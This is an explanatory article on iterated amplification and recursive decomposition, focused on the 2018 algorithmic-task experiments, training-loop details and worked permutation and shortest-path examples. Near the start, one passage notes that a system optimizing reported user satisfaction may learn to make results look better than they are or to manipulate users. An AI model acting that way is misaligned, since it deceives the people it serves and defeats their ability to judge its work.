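# Iterated Amplification and Recursive Decomposition for Learning Algorithmic Tasks

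## What it means to learn an algorithm by splitting problems

Iterated amplification is a method for training a machine learning model on problems for which nobody has the correct answers. A person or a program splits a hard problem into easier ones, the model answers those, and the combined answer becomes the model's training target for the hard problem. Over many rounds, the model can in principle progress from questions that need a single looked-up fact to questions that need a long chain of steps. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the idea in 2016. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested it on five algorithmic tasks, which are problems with one correct answer that a known procedure can compute, such as finding the shortest path through a network of points.

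### Where training labels come from

The 2018 model learned by supervised learning, in which a training program compares the model's output for each input with a label, the answer the model should have given. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its output slightly closer to the label. After enough examples, the model usually does well on similar inputs that were not in its training data. A ground-truth label is one that is known to be correct and comes from an outside source or program.

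Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by who or what can provide the training labels. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge how well a car drives. For other tasks, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, neither is enough. A model could imitate human judgments of the designs, but those may be far from the best available, and waiting to see how real transit systems turn out would provide new data only after about ten years.

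Developers often fall back on a measurable proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system that optimizes hard for reported satisfaction may learn to make results look better than they are or to manipulate the users. A shortage of training signals is therefore a safety problem as well as an engineering one.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, illustrates a solution with another task too big for one person to do or judge, defending a large computer network. A person can break the task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. At the smallest scale, a person can tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If people can both split tasks and judge the smallest pieces, then labels for large tasks can be built up from labels for small ones. But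 Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in a set of research proposals called *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, call it a strong assumption that people can break every task down into slightly easier ones.

### Recursion

Computer scientists call this way of solving problems recursion. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) define it by its base cases, which can be answered without further splitting, and by rules that reduce every other case toward the base cases.

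Adding long numbers on paper works this way. To add 478 and 356, we start with the last column, 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. What remains is an addition one column shorter, 47 plus 35, with a 1 carried in. We apply the same rule to the next column (7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1) and then to the last one left (4 + 3 + 1 = 8). The base case is when no columns are left, and the answer is then 834. The rule doesn't depend on the length of the numbers, so someone who has checked it for every pair of digits and carry, and has checked the stopping condition, knows that the method works for numbers of any length. A neural network that learns from finished sums offers no such assurance. Cai and colleagues suspect that such networks fail on longer inputs because they rely on incidental features of the training examples, such as their length.

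An addition problem shrinks by one column at a time, but other problems split into several smaller ones. Evans and colleagues give the example of 384 × 19, which splits into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19. Each of those splits again, down to single-digit products and multiplications by ten. These splits form a tree, and in general the number of pieces in it can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so working through the whole tree is impractical for large problems.

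Iterated amplification avoids expanding the full tree of subproblems by working from the bottom up. If a model has already learned to answer 300 × 19 = 5,700 and 84 × 19 = 1,596 directly, adding those answers gives 7,296, which can serve as the label for 384 × 19. Once the model has learned products of that size, they can serve as pieces of larger ones. Each new label requires only one level of splitting, however deep the full tree would be, but its accuracy depends on the model's own answers to the smaller problems.

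### Graphs, transformers and the single pass

Many of the experiments on this idea use graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. In a directed graph, each edge runs one way, and the distance from one vertex to another is the fewest edges one must follow to get from the first to the second. The largest graphs in the 2018 shortest-path task had 64 vertices and 128 edges, and the model received each graph as an unordered list of vertex pairs, one pair per edge.

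The model was a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's large language models. A transformer turns each input item into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every item draw information from the others. Christiano and colleagues used six layers to read the graph and three more to process the question.

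A single pass is one run of the model from input to answer, with no intermediate text and no further calls to the model. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps of computation a pass can perform, and this limit does not increase when the graph gets bigger. Language models can get around this limit with chain of thought, writing intermediate steps as text and reading them back before answering.

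### Search that a network imitates

Training a fast network to copy the good answers of a slower process had already worked well in board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their version Expert Iteration. The expert is a tree search, a program that explores many continuations from a position before it picks a move. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move at once. The apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, the expert searches each position and records the best moves it finds, and a new apprentice trains to predict those moves. The new apprentice then guides the next round of searches, which makes the expert stronger.

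Anthony and colleagues tested both halves on the board game Hex. An apprentice trained to imitate a search with 10,000 simulated games per move played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the apprentice guided the search, the guided version won 97% of its games against the plain one. Doubling the simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

The most famous instance of the loop is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind announced in October 2017. It started from random play and saw no human games (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). It ran 1,600 simulations for every move, and its network trained to match the move probabilities the search produced and to predict who would win. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that after three days of training it won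 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That December, DeepMind's researchers extended the approach to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

Christiano described the amplifying half of such a loop, without a game, a year before AlphaGo Zero. *Capability amplification* (2016) starts with a weak question-answering system and a person who can consult it as often as time allows. Suppose someone asks whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The system cannot answer that, but it can answer how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a liter of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person concludes from these answers that sugar is about six times more soluble, so together they have answered a question the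 system could not answer alone.

The day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Christiano compared it to a question-answering system in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero's network learns to bypass a slow search, and a question-answering system could similarly learn to bypass the slow process of splitting a question and answering the parts.

The parallel with AlphaGo Zero fails in one important respect, because iterated amplification has no external measure of success. Every game of Go ends with a winner, so a network that drifts into bad habits will eventually lose games, and those losses will appear in the training data. In iterated amplification, what counts as a good answer depends only on how the decomposer, the person or program that splits the problem, chooses sub-questions and combines their answers. A reader raised this concern under Christiano's post.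 The response was that AlphaGo Zero is indeed better grounded and more likely to be stable, and that this concern was part of the motivation for the experiments.

### Why researchers chose problems with known answers

To test whether the training loop works without correct answers to learn from, researchers need tasks where they can detect failure. Transit planning is a poor test because nobody could tell a good result from a confident wrong one. Finding shortest paths is ideal because a standard program computes every distance exactly, so researchers can grade the learner against the program's answers while keeping them out of the training data. OpenAI described the five tasks as having direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know".

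The learner trained without correct answers to the full problems. It had a rule for splitting them and true answers to the smallest questions, such as whether an edge runs from one given vertex to another. This imitates a person who knows how the pieces of a solution fit together but could not produce the whole solution. Because the correct answers to the full problems are known, the researchers could also train the same kind of network on them for comparison. The learner trained without those answers did only slightly worse on these tasks.

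A short hand-written program did the splitting that a human would do in a real application. So, as Christiano and colleagues say, their experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate such messy splits. Toy tasks can test the narrower worry that a model trained on its own combined answers will get worse instead of better.

### Recursion for training and recursion in use

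The 2018 experiments used recursion only to produce training data. Once trained, the model gets a graph and a question and answers in a single pass, without the splitting rule. It may well have learned a quite different method. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because splitting an interesting problem into independent pieces is often much less efficient than solving it as a whole. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the same approach in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. They combine a model's answers to simple problems into labels for harder ones, train on those labels, and then test whether the model can answer the harder problems directly.

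The alternative is to keep the recursion and run it every time someone uses the model. Cai and colleagues did this early on with a network that adds numbers by running a program that calls itself once per column. Each call starts with a blank memory, so the network never has to deal with the length of the number.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, do the same with language models. Their model can pause, write out a sub-question and hand it to a fresh copy of itself. The copy works in its own context (the text a model can read at one time) and returns only its final answer. They proved that contexts of length proportional to *S* are enough for any problem solvable in time 2 to the power *O*(*S*), as long as *S* is at least the length of the input and there is no limit on the number of paused contexts. The theorem shows that a suitable model exists,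 but not that training will find it.

Dropping the recursion after training makes the model faster, since it can answer 384 × 19 in one call where the full tree would need many. But that one call must then do everything the tree computed, and Evans and colleagues warn that in general an exponential tree of calls will not fit. Keeping the recursion lets every step stay small, but the system must then make all the calls for every question and still needs a way to split problems when it is used.

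AlphaGo Zero played much better with search than without it. Silver and colleagues rated the final program both ways on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. It scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network chose moves in a single pass, a difference of more than 2,000 points. The network had still clearly learned a great deal, since its score without search was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the program that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

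The two can be combined. AlphaGo Zero used its search both to train the network and to play matches. Evans and colleagues proposed the same for iterated amplification, where a model trained to answer directly would still split harder questions when there is enough compute for the extra calls.

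## The training loop of iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues call the learner X and the decomposer H. In their experiments, H was the short program that stood in for a person. They write Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. H receives a question, asks copies of X sub-questions, and gives a final answer after seeing the replies. X is then trained to give the same final answer directly.

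X starts out untrained and answers at random, so at first Amplify^H(X) can do no more than H can do alone. As X improves, H goes from producing all the answers to coordinating copies of X. The loop can keep making progress as long as H with several copies of X does better than a single copy. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth training on. The copies can also work one after another, so they can handle a problem whose second step depends on the result of the first.

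### Four processes in parallel

Each time H works through a question Q, the training program saves a transcript (Q, Q1, A1, ..., Qk, Ak, A), where Q1 is the first sub-question, A1 is the reply to it, and A is H's final answer. The researchers fix the number of sub-questions, k, in advance. H picks each sub-question after seeing the earlier replies, so Q2 can use A1.

Four processes run at the same time:

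1. The program draws questions at random, H answers them with help from X, and the program stores the transcripts.
2. A second network, H', trains on the transcripts to predict what H does, which means each sub-question and the final answer.
3. The program draws more questions, H' and X answer them together, and the program keeps only the question and the final answer, (Q, A).
4. X trains on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning.

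If a person had to help make every label, X would quickly run out of labels, so H' takes over that role. H' needs far fewer demonstrations than X needs examples, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, and X does the rest. H' never receives the whole problem, only the sequence of questions and replies, and it can copy symbols from earlier in that sequence.

H records transcripts throughout training because H' must predict how H will respond to X's replies, and those replies change as X improves. Early in training, many of the replies are nonsense, and H returns a special "?" symbol when they are inconsistent or inconclusive. An H' trained only on these early transcripts would have few examples of how H responds to sensible replies.

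Other accounts describe the method in stages, which makes it easier to follow. In Evans and colleagues' version, a single model first learns to answer the easiest problems and to split problems. It then alternates between amplification, in which it solves slightly harder problems by splitting them, and distillation, in which it trains to solve those problems in one call. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a series of systems, each of which helps to label the training data for the next. Shin and colleagues actually run their 2026 experiments in separate rounds, with the model from one round labelling the problems for the next. They don't need an H' because they supply the splits themselves. The 2018 loop has no separate rounds, so X can be learning hard questions while it is still getting better at easy ones.

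### A worked example

Permutation powering, one of the five tasks, is small enough to follow by hand. A permutation σ rearranges a set of elements. We can picture it as arrows between the elements, with one arrow leaving each element and one arriving at each. Then σ(x) is the element that the arrow from x points to, and σ^n(x) is the element we reach after following n arrows from x.

Take five elements with the arrows 1→3→5→2→4→1, and suppose the question is σ^7(1). H has two rules, one for even powers and one for odd powers:

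- σ^(2n)(x) = σ^n(σ^n(x))
- σ^(2n+1)(x) = σ(σ^n(σ^n(x)))

Seven is 2 × 3 + 1, so the second rule applies. To take seven steps, H takes three, then three more from wherever that leads, and then one.

| Sub-question | Who answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| σ^3(1) | X | 2 |
| σ^3(2) | X | 3 |
| σ(3) | lookup | 5 |

The final answer is 5, and following seven arrows from 1 confirms it. H needed the reply to the first sub-question before it could ask the second.

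To produce this label, X must already be able to take three steps from any element, but no more than three. This gives X one new training pair, which consists of the list of arrows and the question σ^7(1), with the answer 5. The pair does not include the intermediate results 2 and 3. Memorizing the answer would help X little, because the program keeps drawing new permutations at random. X has to find a way to get from a list of arrows and an exponent to the right element that also works for permutations it has never seen.

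X learned to compute σ^3(x) from the same rules. With n = 1, the even rule gives σ^2(x) from two lookups, and the odd rule gives σ^3(x) = σ(σ(σ(x))) from three. H can therefore label squares and cubes without help from X, so those labels are correct from the start. Powers 4 to 7 need only powers 2 and 3, powers 8 to 15 need only powers 4 to 7, and two more doublings reach 63, the highest power in the task.

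X progresses from low powers to high ones without a set schedule. Training includes questions about all the powers from 2 to 63 from the beginning, but the early labels for high powers are mostly worthless because they come from random replies. Once X answers squares and cubes reliably, the labels for powers 4 to 7 become good, X learns those, and the next group follows. The program discards each pair after using it about ten times, so labels produced while X was still inaccurate don't stay in the training data for long.

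In the learning curves that Christiano and colleagues plotted for this task, Amplify^H'(X), the version with the imitator in place of H, soon gets nearly all squares and cubes right. X always lags slightly behind it on questions of the same depth because X is trained to imitate it. Amplify^H'(X) in turn does slightly worse on each group of powers than X does on the group below, because one correct label requires several correct replies. The spread of errors matters so much for the method because these small losses could add up over many levels.

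### Contexts and lookups

The question σ^7(1) is meaningless without the list of arrows, background that Christiano and colleagues call the context. In a realistic application, the context might be a hundred-page design document and the question might be what the design's largest risks are. A person can often split such a question without reading the whole document, and H likewise looks at only small pieces of the context, while X reads all of it.

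Most of the computation needed to answer a question goes into reading the context, so the researchers divided X into a part that encodes the context and a part that answers questions about the encoding. This way, X encodes each context once and reuses the encoding for every question about it. Each training batch held 50 contexts, with as many questions per context as the context had facts, which by the end of training was 64 or 128, depending on the task. Sub-questions concern the same context as the original question, so they can share its encoding too. Reusing encodings made training about ten times faster.

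A lookup such as σ(3) is a primitive question, simple enough for H to answer correctly without asking X. Facts about the context enter the labels only through primitive questions. Without them, the loop could settle on answers that are consistent with each other but all wrong. Suppose X answered every question with the element it was asked about, so that σ^2(1) = 1, σ^4(1) = 1 and so on. H finds σ^4(1) by asking X for σ^2 twice, so the label would also be 1 and would reinforce the mistake. But H finds σ^2(1) using only lookups, which give the correct label of 5, and X is then trained to match it.

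### Which questions to train on

X can only help with the kinds of questions it has been trained on. A label for σ^63(x) depends on σ^31, which in turn depends on σ^15, σ^7 and σ^3. If the training questions covered only powers from 32 to 63, X would never be trained on σ^31, and the labels for σ^63 would never improve. The training questions must therefore include every sub-question H might ask, along with the questions people care about.

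How often each kind of question comes up also matters, because it affects how the network divides its limited capacity. For permutation powering, the program first picks one of five groups of powers (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63) with equal probability, then picks a power within that group. If it drew evenly from 2 to 63 instead, more than half of the questions would fall in the top group and only about 3% in the bottom one, which all the others depend on.

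This was easy to arrange because the rules for powers make it obvious what H will ask. In a less structured domain, a designer would have to start with the questions they care about and add every subquestion H might ask while answering them. Christiano and colleagues list this among the simplifications in their experiments, and it looks like one of the harder ones to remove, since a human H could ask almost anything.

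Easy questions may be necessary for a second reason. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a harder relative of permutation powering, in which the model has to follow a chain of different permutations. Half of these are in the input, and the model must work out the other half from its training examples. Wang and colleagues proved that if the training examples contain only full-length chains, the data or computation needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Their proof covers a broad class of learning methods that serves as a proxy for the way neural networks train.

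When chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on are added to the training data, the number of examples a simplified transformer needs grows only polynomially, whether the short chains come first or all the lengths are mixed together. Consistent with this result, a standard transformer learned chains of length 4 from 100,000 examples of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but did not learn them when trained on length 4 alone.

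All the labels in that work were correct, so it doesn't show whether a model can safely label its own data. It does suggest that the low powers in permutation powering, which supply the pieces for the labels, probably also make the high powers learnable.

### The curriculum

The curriculum controls the size of the context and is separate from the progression through the powers. Permutations start with 8 elements and grow to 64. The program raises the maximum size whenever X correctly predicts at least 85% of the answers in its training pairs. Half the time, the program draws a context of the current maximum size. Otherwise it draws a size between 8 and that maximum, so X keeps training on small cases.

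The 85% measures agreement with the labels that H' and X made, because the program has no correct answers to compare with. X could therefore pass the threshold even if some of those labels are wrong. The calculation excludes pairs whose answer is "?", since X can easily predict that symbol without learning anything about the task.

X would not have learned these tasks in a reasonable time without a curriculum. A network trained on ground-truth labels needs one too, and Christiano and colleagues used the same curriculum for both kinds of training, so it does not give amplification an advantage over supervised training.

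Shin and colleagues use a fixed schedule instead. In one of their tasks, the model finds a route through connected rooms, and the problems grow by one room per round for twelve rounds. Each round also includes problems of every smaller size. A fixed schedule is simpler, but it moves on to larger problems even when the model is not ready to label them. The 85% rule at least delays larger problems until X has caught up with its current labels.

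### An averaged copy of X makes the labels

In the third process, a copy of X helps to make the labels. The copy's internal numbers, or weights, are an average of X's weights over roughly the last 1,000 batches. A full training run took between 100,000 and 200,000 batches, so the copy lags only slightly behind the X being trained.

The trick comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation (the Q refers to this estimate, not to a question). It improves each estimate using its own estimates for the next situation. When a neural network produces the estimates, every adjustment also shifts the targets the network is being trained to match. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes such a network as "chasing its own tail", and in bad cases the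 estimates grow without limit.

The usual remedy is a target network, a delayed copy that supplies the targets. One version periodically copies the current weights into the target network and keeps it fixed between copies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a compromise, since learning can become unstable if the targets change at every step and would stop if they never changed. Another version keeps a running average, retaining about 99.9% of the old average and adding 0.1% of the current weights at each step. This gives a horizon of about 1,000 steps, the same as in the 2018 experiments.

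Christiano and colleagues report that averaging seemed to make training more stable in early experiments and did not noticeably slow it down. This is fairly weak evidence, but the reasoning behind averaging applies well to other setups. If X gets worse for a few dozen batches, the averaged copy barely changes, so the labels may correct X. Shin and colleagues get a similar effect by training in separate rounds, because the model that makes the labels stays frozen for a whole round.

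### The same loop with a reward

Iterated amplification resembles Q-learning in more than its use of an averaged copy. *Reinforcement Learning* works through an example with three squares in a row, where leaving the last square in the right direction earns a reward of 1 and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. All estimates start at zero. In the first attempt, the system happens to leave the last square in the right direction, so the estimate for that move becomes 1. In the second, the estimate for moving from the middle square to the last one becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, the estimate for moving from the first square to the middle one becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each update uses only the estimates one step ahead, but by the third attempt the reward has affected the estimate for the first square.

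In permutation powering, squares and cubes correspond to the last square. Each label depends on what X has already learned one level down. Christiano and colleagues see both methods, and Expert Iteration, as related to dynamic programming, in which a computer solves the smallest problems first and stores the answers in a table for use in larger ones. For a permutation of 64 elements and powers from 2 to 63, that table would have 3,968 entries, and each new permutation would need a new table. A neural network replaces the table and, if training works, handles new permutations without being retrained.

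Expert Iteration, in which a network learns to imitate a tree search, takes much larger steps than iterated amplification. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes each search as an improvement over many moves at once, unlike methods that look one move ahead. In permutation powering, H makes a label from at most three sub-questions. According to Anthony and colleagues, how fast their loop learns depends on how much better the expert is than the network and how closely the next network can match the expert. Both factors also matter in iterated amplification. One level of splitting makes the expert only modestly better than X, so the loop needs many small gains, and X has to retain most of each gain.

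Unlike Q-learning and Expert Iteration, iterated amplification has no outside reward to learn from. OpenAI described it as building a training signal from scratch, whereas expert iteration reinforces one that already exists. "From scratch" is a little strong, since the lookups are always correct, but it is accurate for every question that takes more than a lookup.

For example, suppose H's rule for odd powers left out the final step, so that σ^(2n+1)(x) became σ^n(σ^n(x)). Then σ^3 would take two steps instead of three, σ^7 four instead of seven, and the label for σ^7(1) would be 4. X could learn this rule just as well as the correct one. Its agreement with the labels would rise, the curriculum would advance, and nothing in the loop would reveal the error.

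When H is a human, the dependence on H is intentional. For example, X is supposed to learn how people weigh cost against convenience when they compare two transit designs, and no external reward specifies this. Instead of using supervised learning, X could also be trained to maximize a reward defined by Amplify^H(X). Christiano and colleagues expect many important applications to work this way.

### One level of splitting per label

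H breaks each question down by only one level and leaves the sub-questions to X. A label for σ^63(x) takes two calls to X and one lookup, no matter how much training X needed to learn σ^31. Expanding every sub-question down to lookups would take 63 lookups, as many as applying σ one step at a time. If training succeeds, X approximates what Christiano and colleagues describe as an exponentially large team of copies of H.

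X's training data doesn't include the sub-questions that produced each label, so X need not work the way such a team would. In the example above, 1 lies on a cycle of five elements, so seven steps lead to the same place as two. A network that found the length of the cycle and took the remainder could answer σ^7(1) without computing σ^3. H's rules do not mention cycles, and the loop would neither encourage nor hinder this shortcut. So someone who has read H's rules and is satisfied that they are correct still doesn't know how the trained X arrives at its answers.

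## How shortest path and the other tasks are split

In permutation powering, each sub-question is about half the size of the original, so repeated splitting has to end. Of the four other tasks Christiano and colleagues tested, wildcard search and sequential assignments also break down into smaller and smaller questions. In union find and shortest path, H cannot tell which sub-question would bring it closer to the answer, so it has to ask X that as well.

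| Task | Context at full size | Questions | Lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard search | A function *f* that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits | What is the sum of *f* over all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1*0`? | What is *f* for one string? |
| Sequential assignments | A table for a function *f* of two numbers from 1 to 8, and 64 definitions such as *x* := 7 or *x* := *f*(*y*, *z*) | What is the value of *x*? | What is the definition of *x*? What is *f*(*a*, *b*)? |
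| Union find | 64 vertices in 8 separate trees, with one tagged vertex per tree | What is the tag in the tree that contains *x*? What is a vertex on the path from *x* to the tagged vertex? How far away is the tagged vertex? | What is a random neighbor of *x*? Are *x* and *y* connected? Does *x* have a tag, and which? |
| Shortest path | A directed graph with 64 vertices and 128 edges | What is the distance from *x* to *y*? What is the first vertex on the path from *x* to *y*? | What is a random neighbor of *x*? Is there an edge from *x* to *y*? |

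### Wildcard search and sequential assignments

In a wildcard pattern, `*` stands for either digit. H replaces the first `*` with 0 and asks X for the sum, does the same with 1, and adds the two answers. For `0**1*0`, H asks about `00*1*0` and `01*1*0`, and if X answers 4 and −2, the label is 2. Patterns with a single wildcard need only two lookups, so their labels are correct from the start.

Splitting all the way down doubles the number of pieces with every wildcard, so a pattern of six wildcards expands into 64 lookups. Any correct method has to read all 64 values to answer that one question, but full splitting is wasteful when a program answers many questions about the same function, as the training program does. Expanding each of the 665 patterns with at least one wildcard separately would take 4,032 lookups, while a program that stored every sum it worked out would need 64 lookups and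 665 additions. H asks two sub-questions per label, however many wildcards the pattern has.

In the sequential assignments task, the first eight variables receive random numbers, and each later variable is *f* of two random earlier ones. To evaluate a variable defined as *f*(*y*, *z*), H looks up the definition, asks X for the values of *y* and *z*, and then looks up *f* of the two answers in the table.

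Direct recursion can repeat a huge amount of work here because it re-evaluates a variable every time a later definition refers to it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 19* (2011) illustrates this with the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. If every definition likewise referred to the two variables just before it, direct recursion would return to the starting variables almost 600 billion times to evaluate the 64th, whereas working through the list in order would take 64 evaluations.

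Christiano and colleagues say that direct recursion is inefficient for all of their tasks. That is true of the worst case here, but a plain recursive program could have easily handled typical examples from the experiment. The random definitions often refer far back in the list, so a variable chosen at random takes only about 13 evaluations on average.

### Union find

Union find is named after a standard method for tracking which items belong to the same group. The context is a forest, which is a set of trees (connected graphs without cycles). One vertex in each tree has a number from 1 to 8, called a tag here to distinguish it from training labels. The main text of the 2018 paper describes the task as finding the root of a tree, but in the detailed version the trees have no roots, and the tagged vertex takes the root's place.

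H first asks X for a vertex on the path from *x* to the tagged vertex. If X answers *y*, H then asks for the tag in the tree that contains *y*. The second question is easier than the original if *y* is closer to the tag, but H cannot check this with any lookup. Without X's help, H can only move to a random neighbor. In a tree of eight vertices in a line, a random walk from one end to a tag at the other takes 49 steps on average, while the direct route takes seven.

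This rule is simplified. Christiano and colleagues don't print the full one but say it involves ideas similar to those for shortest path. Presumably H uses the question about distance to compare two candidate vertices. Readers can look for the exact rule in the original code, which Christiano has published, according to the LessWrong post *Usable implementation of IDA available*.

### The two procedures for shortest path

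For shortest path, the 2018 paper gives H's procedures in full. A vertex counts as a neighbor of *x* if an edge runs from *x* to it. To find the distance from *x* to *y*, H does the following:

1. Look up whether there is an edge from *x* to *y*. If there is, return 1.
2. Ask X for the first vertex on the path from *x* to *y*, and call the answer *z*.
3. Look up whether *z* is a neighbor of *x*. If it isn't, return "?".
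4. Ask X for the distance from *z* to *y*, add 1, and return the result.

To find the first vertex on the path from *x* to *y*, H uses a second procedure:

1. Ask X for the first vertex on the path from *x* to *y*, and call the answer *z*.
2. Get another candidate, *w*. Choose at random between asking X the same question again and looking up a random neighbor of *x*.
3. Look up whether *z* and *w* are neighbors of *x*. If neither is, return a random neighbor of *x*. If only one is, return that one.
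4. If both are, ask X how far each of them is from *y*, and return the closer one.

The second procedure begins by asking the same question it is supposed to answer. If H ran it as an ordinary recursion, H would keep asking that question forever, even in a graph of three vertices. The distance procedure depends on the second procedure, so it would never finish either, unless *y* were a neighbor of *x*.

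Repeating the question does no harm in training, because X answers it immediately with whatever it has learned so far. The procedure compares X's current proposal for the first vertex with an alternative and keeps the better one, so it doesn't have to find the vertex from scratch.

Take a graph of six vertices with these eight edges:

A→B, A→C, B→A, B→D, C→E, D→E, E→F, F→A

The shortest route from A to F is A→C→E→F, which has three edges. Going through B takes four. Suppose that X, partway through training, correctly gives 2 as the distance from C to F but gives 5 as the distance from B to F, which is actually 3. Asked for the first vertex on the path from A to F, X answers B. H then looks up a random neighbor of A and gets C. Both are neighbors of A, so H compares X's two distances, 5 and 2, and returns C. The label is correct despite X's error because only the order of the two distances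 matters.

The distance procedure needs more from X. The label for the distance from A to F depends on which first vertex X proposes:

| X's proposal | What H finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| C | A neighbor of A, and X puts it 2 from F | 3 (correct) |
| B | A neighbor of A, and X puts it 5 from F | 6 |
| E | Not a neighbor of A | ? |

In the last row, E is on the shortest path and is 1 from F, so without the check the label would have been 2, which is too short. But the check only catches impossible proposals. B passes it, and nothing marks the label 6 as less reliable than the label 3.

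X also trains on the "?" labels, so it learns to answer "?" where H does. X could get stuck if "?" answers kept producing more "?" labels, but the first-vertex procedure prevents this because it always returns a real neighbor of *x*, never "?". X learns from this to propose real neighbors, and the check in the distance procedure starts to pass.

### Two problems in the printed procedure

In the 2018 paper, the last step of the first-vertex procedure compares how far both candidates are "from z", where *z* is the first candidate. This must be a misprint for the target *y*. With *z*, the comparison would not involve the target, so H would make the same choice between two given candidates for every destination. But from A, the right first vertex is C on the way to F and B on the way to D. Because edges run one way, H needs the distance from each candidate to the target, not the distance back.

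A smaller problem is that a footnote defines the distance from a vertex to itself as the length of the shortest cycle through it, instead of 0. Read literally, this makes the first-vertex procedure fail for some direct neighbors. For example, there is an edge from A to C, so the first vertex on the path from A to C is C. But if the candidates are B and C, H compares the distance from B to C (2) with the distance from C to itself (4) and returns B. This error cannot affect the distances, because the distance procedure checks for a direct edge before finding a first vertex.

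### How the answers can improve

Correct distances spread outward from the target. In the example, a lookup shows that E is 1 from F. C and D each have E as their only neighbor, so once X has learned the distance from E, H can label both of them as 2. After that, H can correctly label A and B as 3.

X's proposals for the first vertex also have to improve, and an example shows how they can. Suppose *x* has two neighbors, only one of which is on a shortest path, and X already identifies correctly which is closer to the target. Suppose also that X's answers vary between calls because the program samples them from the probabilities X assigns. If X proposes the right neighbor half the time, at least one of H's two candidates is right 75% of the time, and so is the label. Once X matches those labels, the next ones are right 91% of the time, then 97%, then 99%.

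The random neighbor matters most when X is consistently wrong. H looks up a random neighbor about half the time, and half of those lookups find the right one, so about a quarter of the labels are correct even if X always proposes the wrong neighbor. If H could only ask X again, both candidates would be the same wrong vertex, and the label would be wrong too.

Wrong distances can support each other too. In the example, A and B are neighbors. Suppose X gives both a distance of 1 from F and proposes each as the first step from the other. X gives C and D their correct distance of 2, so they look worse and H keeps the wrong proposals. The table shows what happens next if X learns every label perfectly, H always draws the other neighbor as its second candidate, and ties leave the proposal unchanged.

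| Round | Distance A to F | Distance B to F | First vertex from A | First vertex from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | B | A |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | B | A |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | B | A |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | C | D |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | C | D |

The false distances rise because each label is one more than X's answer for a neighbor. They cannot settle while A and B point at each other, since each distance would have to be one greater than the other. Eventually the routes through C and D look shorter, and H switches to them.

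The same reasoning works for any graph in which every vertex can reach the target. Suppose the distances have stopped changing and H has tried every neighbor. The distance then falls by one at each step along the chosen first vertices, and only a vertex with a direct edge to the target can have a distance of 1, so each answer is the length of a real route. If a shorter route existed, H would have found it in one of the comparisons. The only stable set of answers is therefore the correct one, provided X can reproduce its labels exactly.

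### Comparison with dynamic programming

Evans and colleagues compare H's procedure with the equation that dynamic programming uses for shortest paths. Their equation removes the last edge of the route, whereas H removes the first. Written in H's direction, with *d* for distance, it becomes:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if there is an edge from *x* to *y*, and otherwise 1 + min { *d*(*z*, *y*) | *z* a neighbor of *x* }

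Evans and colleagues call H's version slightly more complicated. The complication is that H never takes the minimum over all neighbors at once, because it has no lookup that lists them and the number of sub-questions per label is fixed in advance. Instead, H compares two candidates at a time, and X's answer to the first-vertex question records the best one so far.

Computing the equation by plain recursion can also fail. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, it takes infinite time if the graph has cycles, because the distance from A depends on the distance from B, which depends on the distance from A. The standard fix is to add a counter and ask for the shortest path that uses at most *k* edges. Each answer then depends only on answers for *k* − 1, so the recursion ends. The resulting Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the distances from one vertex to all the others in a graph of 64 vertices and 128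 edges with about 8,000 edge checks. H's questions have no counter, so any order comes from X, which can learn short distances reliably before long ones.

Internet routers have long used a method even closer to H's. *RIP Version 2* (Malkin, 1998) specifies the Routing Information Protocol, in which each router stores the first router on the route to each destination and the total distance. These are the same two answers X learns to give. A router receives its neighbors' distance estimates, adds the distance to each neighbor, and takes the smallest total. In practice, routers keep the best route so far and replace it when a better one arrives.

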